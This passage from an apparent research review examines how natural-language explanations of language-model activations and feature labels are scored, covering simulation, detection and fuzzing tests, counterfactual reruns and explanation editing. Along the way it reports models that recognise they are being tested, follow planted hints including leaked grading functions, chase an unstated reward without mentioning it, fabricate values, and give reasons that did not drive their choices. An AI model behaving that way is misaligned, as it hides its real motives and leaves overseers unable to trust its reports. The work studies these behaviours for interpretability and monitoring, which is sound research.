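The false sentence about Dahl gets the best scores in the table because all its names are right and only the relation between them is wrong. The true statement about the capital of Norway scores no better than the one about Bergen, because the word "Norway" isn't in the minutes. A list of aliases would help with different names for the same place but couldn't cover every paraphrase.

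The last row describes a problem that summaries rarely have. In the rhyming experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explanation at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" contained "rabbit", a word not yet in the text. Steering gave independent evidence that the word mattered, but a search of the text up to that point would have marked it as invented. Searching the model's continuations as well would find the word only if the model went on to write it.

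Some informative names may never appear in the text. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, NLA explanations sometimes mentioned the benchmark by name. The model has no reason to write "SWE-bench" while solving an ordinary programming problem, but the name in an explanation is evidence that the model recognized the test. Rewarding a verbalizer only for names in the text would discourage it from including this one.

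### Quotations and the amount of false text

Quotations suit exact search because a passage either contains the quoted words or doesn't. In the carrot example, one explanation mentioned an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Another quoted the first line of the poem as "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it". An exact search rejects both, although the second is close to the real line, which contains five of its eight words. Giving partial credit for shared words would separate the two but would also bring back the problems of ROUGE.

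A judge can also quote the source as evidence for its verdict, as Lek and colleagues require theirs to do. To show that "Bergen" is wrong, it could quote "met in Oslo", which a reader could check quickly. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they support the verdict. For example, a judge could mistakenly quote "elected Ingrid Dahl as chair" to support the claim that Dahl elected the committee.

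Lek and colleagues also report the share of tokens inside faulty claims, counting each token once even if it belongs to several such claims. This share can differ greatly between NLAs with similar shares of faulty claims. With standard training, it was 68.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 41.5% for Apertus, although their shares of faulty claims were less than three percentage points apart. Flow-NLA reduced the token share to 54.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 38.9% for Apertus, and from 44.2% to 33.8% for Gemma-3-12B.

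A low token share doesn't necessarily make an explanation safer to read. Replacing Oslo with Bergen changes only a token or two, but the city may be the fact the reader needs. Token share is more useful for estimating how much text a person would have to delete.

### Repetition as a substitute for the source

Checking whether a claim repeats across neighbouring tokens requires no source text, so it could in principle help assess claims about the model too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims were more often true, but they tested this only with claims about the text.

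Repetition is weaker evidence than it looks because neighbouring activations are not independent. Suppose a true claim has a 60% chance of reappearing in the explanation of any given neighbouring token, and a false one has a 30% chance. If three neighbours were independent, finding the claim in all three explanations would multiply the odds that it is true by 2³ = 8. If the three activations were so similar that the verbalizer included the claim in all three explanations or in none, the odds would only double. Real cases probably fall in between, since neighbouring activations share much of their earlier context.

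A claim that is not repeated can also be true. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but even the explanations of tokens next to that remark did not mention the suspicion. A reader who required the claim to appear several times would have rejected it, even though the model had openly written it.

In the language-switching cases, repetition was more useful than a text search because the persistent mentions gave the researchers a reason to investigate. In the Russian case, the mentions began before the word "vodka" appeared in the English prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

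### Accounts with a record to check

Some written accounts of a model's internals can be checked against a record, because they describe measurements that a program has already made. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains such measurements to non-specialists. ELIA analyses OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways. Attribution estimates how much each input token influenced the output. Function vector analysis compares the activation for a prompt with the average activations for different kinds of task. Circuit tracing follows the influence of learned features from layer to layer.

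Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, receives each chart with a short list of the main values and writes an explanation. The same model then splits its explanation into claims, as FActScore does. A program checks claims about quantities, such as which layer had the highest activation, against the stored data. Qwen2.5-VL judges its own more abstract claims.

| Analysis | Claims that passed | Share |
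|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 181 of 204 | 89% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 | 97% |
| Circuit tracing | 297 of 308 | 96% |

These rates are far higher than those for NLA explanations, partly because the task is easier. Qwen2.5-VL is given the chart and the main values, so it is summarizing a source, while a verbalizer has to infer what an activation means. Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit-tracing scores as "uniformly perfect", although their table includes 11 failed claims.

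A checker can also verify a claim that the record only partly supports. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one explanation claimed that the token "of" connected "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". The checker marked the whole claim as verified because the token's average attribution score was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score is evidence that "of" had some influence on the output, but not that it had the role the explanation described. For the committee minutes, the same kind of check could confirm that "elected" had a high attribution score, but it could not establish (d), that the model expected a list of colleagues.

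The check on abstract claims is weaker. Qwen2.5-VL accepted one claim about the early layers because it matched a "well-established general principle" about what such layers do. That principle makes the claim plausible for language models in general, but it is not evidence from the data on this prompt. Eidt and Feldhus use strict rules, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed to try to limit the risk that the model approves its own mistakes. The rules may help, but the temperature and seed only make the verdicts repeatable, whether they are right or wrong.

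Part of the record is machine-written. In circuit tracing, the checker confirmed that a feature in layer 10 concerned "country-related terms" by finding those words in the feature's label. Qwen2.5-VL had also written that label, from the tokens that most activated the feature. If the label is wrong, any explanation that repeats it will still pass the check.

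## Labels for neurons and features, which have no source document

ELIA's checker accepted the label "country-related terms" without testing when the feature is active. No single document can show this, because a feature label is a claim about every text the model might read. Researchers therefore use the label to predict the feature's activity on a sample of texts, then compare the predictions with the actual activity. The result depends heavily on how they choose the texts.

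### Two claims in every label

Suppose a feature is labeled "elections" and was active at the word "elected" in the committee minutes. Taken strictly, the label means that the feature is active whenever a text mentions an election, and only then. The minutes are consistent with this, but no single document can establish it. A single document can refute it, such as an election report on which the feature is inactive or a soup recipe on which it is active.

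A label that is right about all of 20 randomly chosen texts could still have an error rate of 14% on such texts, since a label with that error rate would make no mistakes on 20 texts about one time in twenty.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for labeling features, gives an example of how each claim can fail. One feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers all the texts that activate the feature (high recall) but also many that don't (low precision). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

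### Predicting the activations

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, with labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 first read texts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a label. A simulator, also a language model, then received the label and predicted the neuron's activation at each token of some other texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

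r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are averages and the sums cover all tokens in all the texts.

Suppose a feature is active only on the names of British monarchs but is labeled "monarchs". The test texts contain 100 tokens, five of which name British monarchs, and the feature's activation is 10 on those five and 0 elsewhere. If no other monarchs appear, the simulator can predict every activation correctly and the label scores 1. If one other token names a king of Norway, the simulator wrongly predicts 10 there too, and the score falls to 0.91. With five tokens naming foreign monarchs, it would fall to 0.69.

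*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a score for neuron labels that used ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. It gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", five random texts will include it about 0.5% of the time. The other 99.5% of the time, the label can get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two years.

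### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is also expensive, because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with simpler tasks. In detection, a judge model reads the label and a list of short texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the tokens marked in each text are the ones that activate the feature. For 100,000 features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the estimated cost is $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

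A label that names the right word but leaves out its context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection. Detection is less strict about position, though, because the judge only has to recognize the right kind of text.

Detection reverses the entailment test used for summaries. When a judge checks a summary's claim against the source, the verdict is the claim's grade. In detection, the judge decides whether a text fits the label, and the feature's activity on that text determines whether the judge was right. The label's grade is the judge's accuracy across many texts.

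That accuracy depends on the negatives, the texts that don't activate the feature. Suppose a judge that makes no mistakes sees 20 negatives and 20 texts that activate the feature. The activating texts are all about British monarchs, and five of them are about Queen Victoria.

| Label | Negatives mention no monarchs | Negatives mention other monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| British monarchs | 100% | 100% |
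| Monarchs | 100% | 50% |
| Queen Victoria | 62.5% | 62.5% |

With easy negatives, "monarchs" scores as well as the correct label. With hard negatives, the judge accepts all 40 texts and is correct on half of them. The label that is too narrow loses points with both kinds of negatives because it misses 15 of the texts that activate the feature.

### Where the negatives come from

Most pipelines choose negatives at random. If one text in 200 mentions a foreign monarch, 20 random negatives will include such a text less than 10% of the time. One such text would lower the accuracy of the label "monarchs" only from 100% to 97.5%. EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision, and Paulo and colleagues also write that the choice of negatives needs more work.

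Some tests have a language model write the texts, and their negatives can be even easier. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a model for five sentences that should activate the feature and five that "should have nothing to do with the interpretation". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test, which a label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on five sentences written to fit the label than on five neutral ones. Suppose the label is "monarchs" and only one of its five sentences, about a British king, activates the feature. The averages might be 2 and 0, so the label passes. "Queen Victoria" also passes, since all five of its sentences activate the feature.

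The choice of metric can also hide that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature activates only on texts that mention a British monarch, which are one in 1,000, and another one in 1,000 texts mention a foreign monarch. Over a large random sample, the label "monarchs" has a balanced accuracy of 99.95%, because it wrongly covers only about 0.1% of the texts that don't activate the feature. But only half of the texts it covers activate the feature, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

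Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) turned this into a sanity check for metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took the correct label for a neuron, added random inputs until the label covered twice as many, and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001. On average across several vision and language models, F1 fell for 99.8% of neurons, but balanced accuracy fell for only 54%. Correlation passed on a representative sample of inputs, falling for 99.9% of neurons, but it failed, falling for only 60%, when half of the sample consisted of the inputs with the strongest activations, as in simulation scoring.

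Texts that activate a similar feature make harder negatives. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) shows why they are needed. Of 722 features that experts had labeled by hand, 101 were labeled "plural nouns", and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The experts' notes sometimes included distinctions that the labels left out, such as that a feature was active mainly in algebra or in scientific texts.

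McCann proposes pairing each feature with several neighbours that are active on similar texts. For each neighbour, the judge compares a text that activates only the feature with one that activates only the neighbour, and the score is how often the judge picks the first as the better match for the label. If the British feature's neighbour is active on French monarchs, the label "monarchs" fits both texts equally well and scores about 0.5. McCann has not yet tried the method on machine-written labels. The method would need about 32 times as many judge calls as detection, and a label might also lose points for failing to separate two nearly identical features.

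McCann's other proposal, which takes less work, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would reduce the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. The proposal is harder to defend because a label can be entirely true of two features in different layers.

### Errors in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron is active whenever its label applies, and whether it is active only then. They chose 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the label.

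Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, so these highly rated labels were wrong for about a third of the phrases they covered and missed half of the tokens that activated the neuron. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. The labels therefore carried information, but much less than their simulation scores suggested.

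Two aspects of the test probably lowered the results. First, it counted any activation above zero, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels generally predict weak activations less well than strong ones. Second, the labels were for neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and autoencoder features get higher scores on the newer tests. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between F1 and simulation scores, but this is less surprising given that the simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range.

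Writing new texts to fit a label can reveal errors in the label that don't show up in natural text. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt". In the paper's sample of natural text, the label matched the feature's strong activations well. But the sentences a model wrote to fit "belt" did not reliably activate the feature, because most sentences about belts don't use the expression.

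FADE therefore reports several scores. One measures whether sentences written from the label activate the feature. Another, called purity, measures whether strong activations in natural text are limited to the labeled concept. In one published set of neuron labels, the 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly above average on the first measure and below average on purity.

### What a feature does to the output

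A label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active may still be wrong about what the feature does. Huang and colleagues tested this by moving a neuron's activation from one prompt to another. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

The researchers found no single neuron that could change an answer in this way, so they changed groups of neurons together. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so useful groups existed, but the labels mostly didn't identify them. The exception was labels about numbers, which did better than chance.

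Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words about reputation, but whose activating texts have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they introduced intervention scoring:

1. The model continues a set of prompts normally.
2. It continues them again with the feature's activation changed.
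3. A scorer estimates how probable the label is after reading each continuation.
4. The score is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability.

If the changed continuations raise the probability of "reputation" from 1% to 4%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A large enough change can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which would be easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that shift the model's next-word predictions by the same average amount. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so discarding every feature that fails detection or fuzzing would remove some that have clear effects.

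Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a simpler output test. They amplified a feature while the model wrote several short texts, did the same for two random features, and asked a judge which of the three sets matched the label. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts and 57% with labels based on the words the feature promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on promoted words were worse at describing the inputs, and labels that used both kinds of information did best overall.

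In one of their examples, a feature was active on texts about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Combining the two descriptions suggests phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Output-based labels can also help with features that seem never to be active, which detection can't test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on such labels, or on the words the features promoted. These prompts activated 62% of the apparently dead features in one part of the model, but only 9% in another.

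Their output test still uses easy alternatives. Texts produced by amplifying a random feature will rarely be about monarchs, so the label "monarchs" would probably pass this test too, even though the feature is for British monarchs. The test would expose the error only if the third option came from a feature for French monarchs.

### Scores for features that were never learned

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were random. In many settings, especially in larger models, labels for the resulting features had fuzzing scores similar to those for a trained model. The scores were near chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random numbers, which removed any consistent relation between words and activations.

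Labels for a random network's features can still be correct. A random network can preserve which word it has read, so one of its features may be active only on "stop", as the label "the word 'stop'" says. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while the trained model's features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A good label score is therefore evidence that the label describes the feature, but not that the model learned anything interesting.

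*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in comparisons between autoencoders. Autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values got label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. Some scores do pass this kind of test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares image-model features with concepts people had marked in the pictures, and its scores fell clearly for untrained autoencoders and random activations.

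The way a scoring program builds its test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. The program marked only strongly active tokens in positive examples, but it decided how many tokens to mark in negative examples by counting all active tokens. Negative examples therefore had more marks on average (3.6, compared with 1.9). A rule that used only the number of marks had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

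The rule had an advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks the negatives had. A version without that information still got 90.2% on 500 new features, against 84.4% for the language models. Chen found no sign that the language models were using the number of marks, and does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 84% is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Researchers found a similar problem in entailment datasets, where a program could often predict the answer from the hypothesis alone.

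Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the label, and repeating the test with labels shuffled between features, much as Denamganaï used mismatched explanations. Cutting texts at random points removed one clue that such a rule could use. On these texts, a simulator's correlation was 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. These scores are better evidence that the labels matter, though they look modest.

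Scores for individual features are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features of two models repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
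| Random draw of texts | About 0 | 0.07–0.18 | 0.16–0.35 |
| Model that wrote the labels | 0.44–0.57 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86–0.93 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.24–0.27 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed detection and simulation scores, which is right for a test of meaning. It did change fuzzing scores, which fits poorly with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of labels (a correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for detection). Their comparison covered only 81 features, and the two teams used different models. All three methods did badly when the texts changed, so a high score from one small sample is weak evidence that one feature's label is better than another's.

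A bad score also doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) test the feature without a label. They show a person or a language model four texts that activate the feature and one that activates only other features, and ask which is the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If readers can reliably find the odd text but the label scores badly, the label probably needs rewriting.

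### Splitting labels and quoting evidence

A label that lists alternatives can be split into separate claims. For example, "elections and appointments" can become two claims, that the feature is active on text about elections and that it is active on text about appointments. Each claim needs its own test texts, because a single score for the whole label could hide a complete failure on appointments if most of the texts were about elections. The claim that nothing else activates the feature also needs its own test.

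A label that combines conditions must not be split. Splitting "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" into "the word 'stop'" and "the words 'don't' and 'won't'" would turn a true label into two false ones. The conditions are more useful for choosing hard negatives that meet one condition but not the other, such as "stop" after "please" or "won't" before "go".

Some labels also state how strongly a feature responds, which yes-or-no tests can't check. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructed 80 artificial features with known correct labels and paired each label with a false one that swapped the strong and medium activations. Both labels agreed on which cases activated the feature, so detection had little basis for distinguishing them. A score that took strength into account rated the correct label higher 42 percentage points more often than detection did, and 76 points more often than a version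 of fuzzing.

Vague wording is harder to deal with. More than 30% of the labels that Huang and colleagues examined contained the phrase "related to". A label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not cover pasta, so two careful judges could grade it differently on the same texts.

Asking the judge to quote evidence, as Lek and colleagues do for explanations of single activations, is much less useful for labels. The words "elected Ingrid Dahl as chair" in the minutes report an election, and the feature's activity there shows that the label was right once. Quotation works better for refuting a label. A judge could quote an election report that left the feature inactive, and a reader could check both the text and the activation.

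## Claims about why the model acted

Suppose a multiple-choice prompt includes the line "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)", and the model answers D. An explanation of the model's activations claims that the hint caused this answer. The transcript contains both the hint and the answer, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model would have answered D without the hint.

None of the checks borrowed from summarization can determine whether a claim about why the model acted is true. A question-answering model finds no answer in the transcript to "Why did the model choose D?" unless the model gave a reason, and that reason may be wrong. An entailment model would label the claim unsupported whether or not it was true. A program that looks for invented words would probably pass it, because the hint, the professor and the answer all appear in the prompt or the reply, even though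 the causal link between them does not.

A researcher can test a claim about why the model acted by deleting the hint and running the model again. If the model now answers B, the hint made the difference. The claim is checked against the result of the rerun, as a summary is checked against its source text.

A rerun also gives a fair test of whether a reader can learn anything new from activations. Denamganaï points out that a model's weights and prompt together determine its activations, so a monitor that could compute with the weights would gain nothing from the activations beyond what it could get from the prompt. No human reader can do that computation, so a reader could in principle learn more about causes from an explanation than from the transcript.

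### Deleting the hint

Denamganaï ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which answered four-option questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. The four kinds of hint were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a leaked grading function, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access. Hints that pointed to a wrong option made Qwen choose that option 15–35 percentage points more often.

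Monitors had to pick the correct explanation for each of the model's answers. When the model switched to the hinted option, the correct explanation was that the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï placed the same hint on the option the model had chosen without a hint. The model nearly always kept its answer, and in those cases the correct explanation was that the hint had changed nothing.

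A monitor that knows the subject can often tell whether a hint changed the model's answer by checking whether the hinted option is correct. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to wrong options, while the model's own choices were usually right. A rule that attributes the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong scored 0.82 on one of the two question sets, where guessing scores 0.5. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on prompts where every hint pointed to a wrong option, which makes the rule useless.

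A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could tell the two cases apart fairly well, scoring 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma. But none of the explanations of activations at that point, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. Monitors that read the explanations closed at most 8% of the gap between their score with mismatched evidence and a perfect score. They also couldn't tell which kind of hint the prompt contained, even though that is a fact about the text.

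The probe may be detecting a conflict between the hint and the option the model would otherwise have chosen. In this experiment, this conflict occurred exactly when the hint changed the answer, so detecting it would still be useful for monitoring. Denamganaï read explanations at only one position, so the hint might appear in explanations at other positions.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. They counted an item as influenced if the model chose the marked option but answered correctly once they removed the square, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. They ran each version five times, kept only items with consistent answers, and ended up with 438 of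 each type, matched for difficulty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar prompt to test whether explanations report that the square marks correct answers. Anyone can check that claim against the prompt, but the rerun is needed to find out whether the square changed the model's answer.

For each item, a judge model read the explanation at the final square, along with 48 other explanations labeled as influenced by the hint or not. It then estimated the probability that the hint had mattered. The judge could use any pattern in the labeled examples that correlated with following hints, so an explanation could help the judge without stating the cause. Scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps and then stopped improving. The NLA design changes that helped on most other tests did not help here.

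Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probes are evidence against this as a general rule. But those probes used other models, and activations from just before the answer. The black-square test used an activation from the hint itself, when the model may not yet have settled on an option.

Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test needs no rerun, because the impossible office tasks guarantee that Qwen invented the value. Phrases such as "mock license records" in the explanations indicated the invention. Averaging the activations over more of the invented passage before explaining them increased detections, until the averaging extended beyond the passage. But the impossibility of the task doesn't establish that Qwen represented the value as false when writing it, which is what an overseer would want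 to know.

### Causes that nobody planted

Hints are convenient because researchers know in advance what to delete. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, extended the method to behaviour whose cause nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
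2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. Opus edits the prompt in 5–15 ways, reruns the model on each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge rates how well the results support the cause that Opus proposes.

The parameter names in the function randomNum(max, min) evidently misled Gemma-3-27B. In 26 of 30 responses (87%), the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. After Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake 57% of the time. A comment explaining what the parameters did reduced the rate only from 87% to 73%.

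Karvonen and colleagues use the results of individual edits as the truth, rather than Opus's written account of a cause, which may still be incomplete. A claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. They discard anything in between. Renaming the parameters moved the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim that renaming them changes the error rate counts as true. Removing all the surrounding code moved it from 87% to 93%, so the claim that this code caused the error counts as false. The gap between the thresholds is wide because rates based on 30 responses are noisy. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points.

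An explanation is then good if it helps someone predict these results. A predictor, which is another language model, reads the transcript and a proposed edit and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It does this with the transcript alone and again with a tool for reading the target model's activations. The scores below, for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, are the chance that the predictor ranks a true claim above a false one:

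| Predictor's evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse-autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, and with a larger set of claims that included vaguer causes.

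The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. A judge found an NLA explanation stating the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by just 0.001, because most of what they suggested was already evident from the transcript.

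The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus apparently treated a cause's absence from the explanations as evidence against that cause, which is unwise when explanations leave out so much.

An explanation can help or mislead a predictor. In one case where the explanations helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA explanations did not mention the difference between models that write text and models that only encode it, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

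In the other case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch, but the user had not named the streamer. Gemma entered "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations described the model as listing famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour. This is the same kind of error as in the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* example, except that the plausible but wrong detail is a cause rather than a book.

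These results seem to conflict with the auditing games, in which NLAs helped an investigator find a hidden motivation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a motivation trained into a model is easier to find because it appears in explanations as foreign to the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually one of many details in the prompt, and all of them might appear in the explanations.

Users of NLAs often reply that explanations are meant to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues also checked this, by describing four behaviours to older Claude models without giving the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated all four with NLAs, including the language switching and the ignored tool result. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people writing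 the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guesses easier. Still, the result suggests that the NLA explanations were more useful for choosing between hypotheses than for supplying new ones.

The same experiments can test the reasons a model gives for its own behavior. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When it picked *Phineas and Ferb*, its written reasoning called the show a big hit. But it picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when the show was at the top of the list, and in 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. The show really was popular, so checking that reason against an encyclopedia would not have revealed that it had little to do with the choice.

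Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model knows the causes of its own behavior better than an outsider does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data to predict the results of edits, both for themselves and for each other. Both improved a great deal, but neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so any advantage from access to its own internals was too small to detect.

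CHIVE has a built-in limitation, because anyone who can run the edit doesn't need an explanation to predict the result. The paper presents it as a stand-in for harder cases that have no clean edit to run, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested drove its behaviour.

### Editing the explanation

Changing a prompt shows which part of the text mattered, but not what the model did with it. Editing an explanation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", tests a claim about the activation itself. If R is the reconstructor, the edit direction is

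Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation),

and the model's activation h becomes

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. Using the difference has the advantage that mistakes common to both reconstructions tend to cancel.

The rhyme on "rabbit" disappeared once α reached 0.5, where the added vector is half as long as the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. So a failed edit may mean only that the researchers intervened at the wrong layer.

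The rhyme edit may have worked simply by promoting a word it contained. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for the token at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting direction over five explanations, and added it to the activation at that token alone. This raised the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't insert the word "odd" or any particular number, so it is better evidence that the activation contained something about the reward that affected the answer. But the idea of a penalty might also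 make a model more obedient in general, which would have the same effect here. The behaviour also depended on the size of the stated reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Editing an explanation can usefully change a model's behaviour even if the explanation is inaccurate. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, edited explanations at 35 points in one maths solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt about its work. Each edit replaced the explanation's prediction of what came next with a sentence about continuing the solution. Vitenko averaged the 35 resulting directions into one and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On the school-maths test GSM8K, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 points.

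Yet this NLA had an FVE of just 0.30 on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web pages and chats. One of its explanations correctly described the model as having found a contradiction, but quoted a sentence that wasn't in the solution. The edit didn't change the quotation, so it appeared in both versions and did not stop the method from working. Vitenko did not test whether passing ordinary hand-written sentences through the same reconstructor would have produced an equally good direction, and therefore does not claim that the explanations were necessary. Oddly, subtracting the direction made the model express more doubt, but a direction built by writing doubt into the explanations did not.

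So a successful edit shows only that the direction the reconstructor attaches to the changed words influences the output roughly as those words suggest. It doesn't support the rest of the explanation. By itself, it also doesn't prove that the original words were true of the activation, because a strong push towards "mouse" might put a mouse in the output whether or not the model had planned a rabbit.

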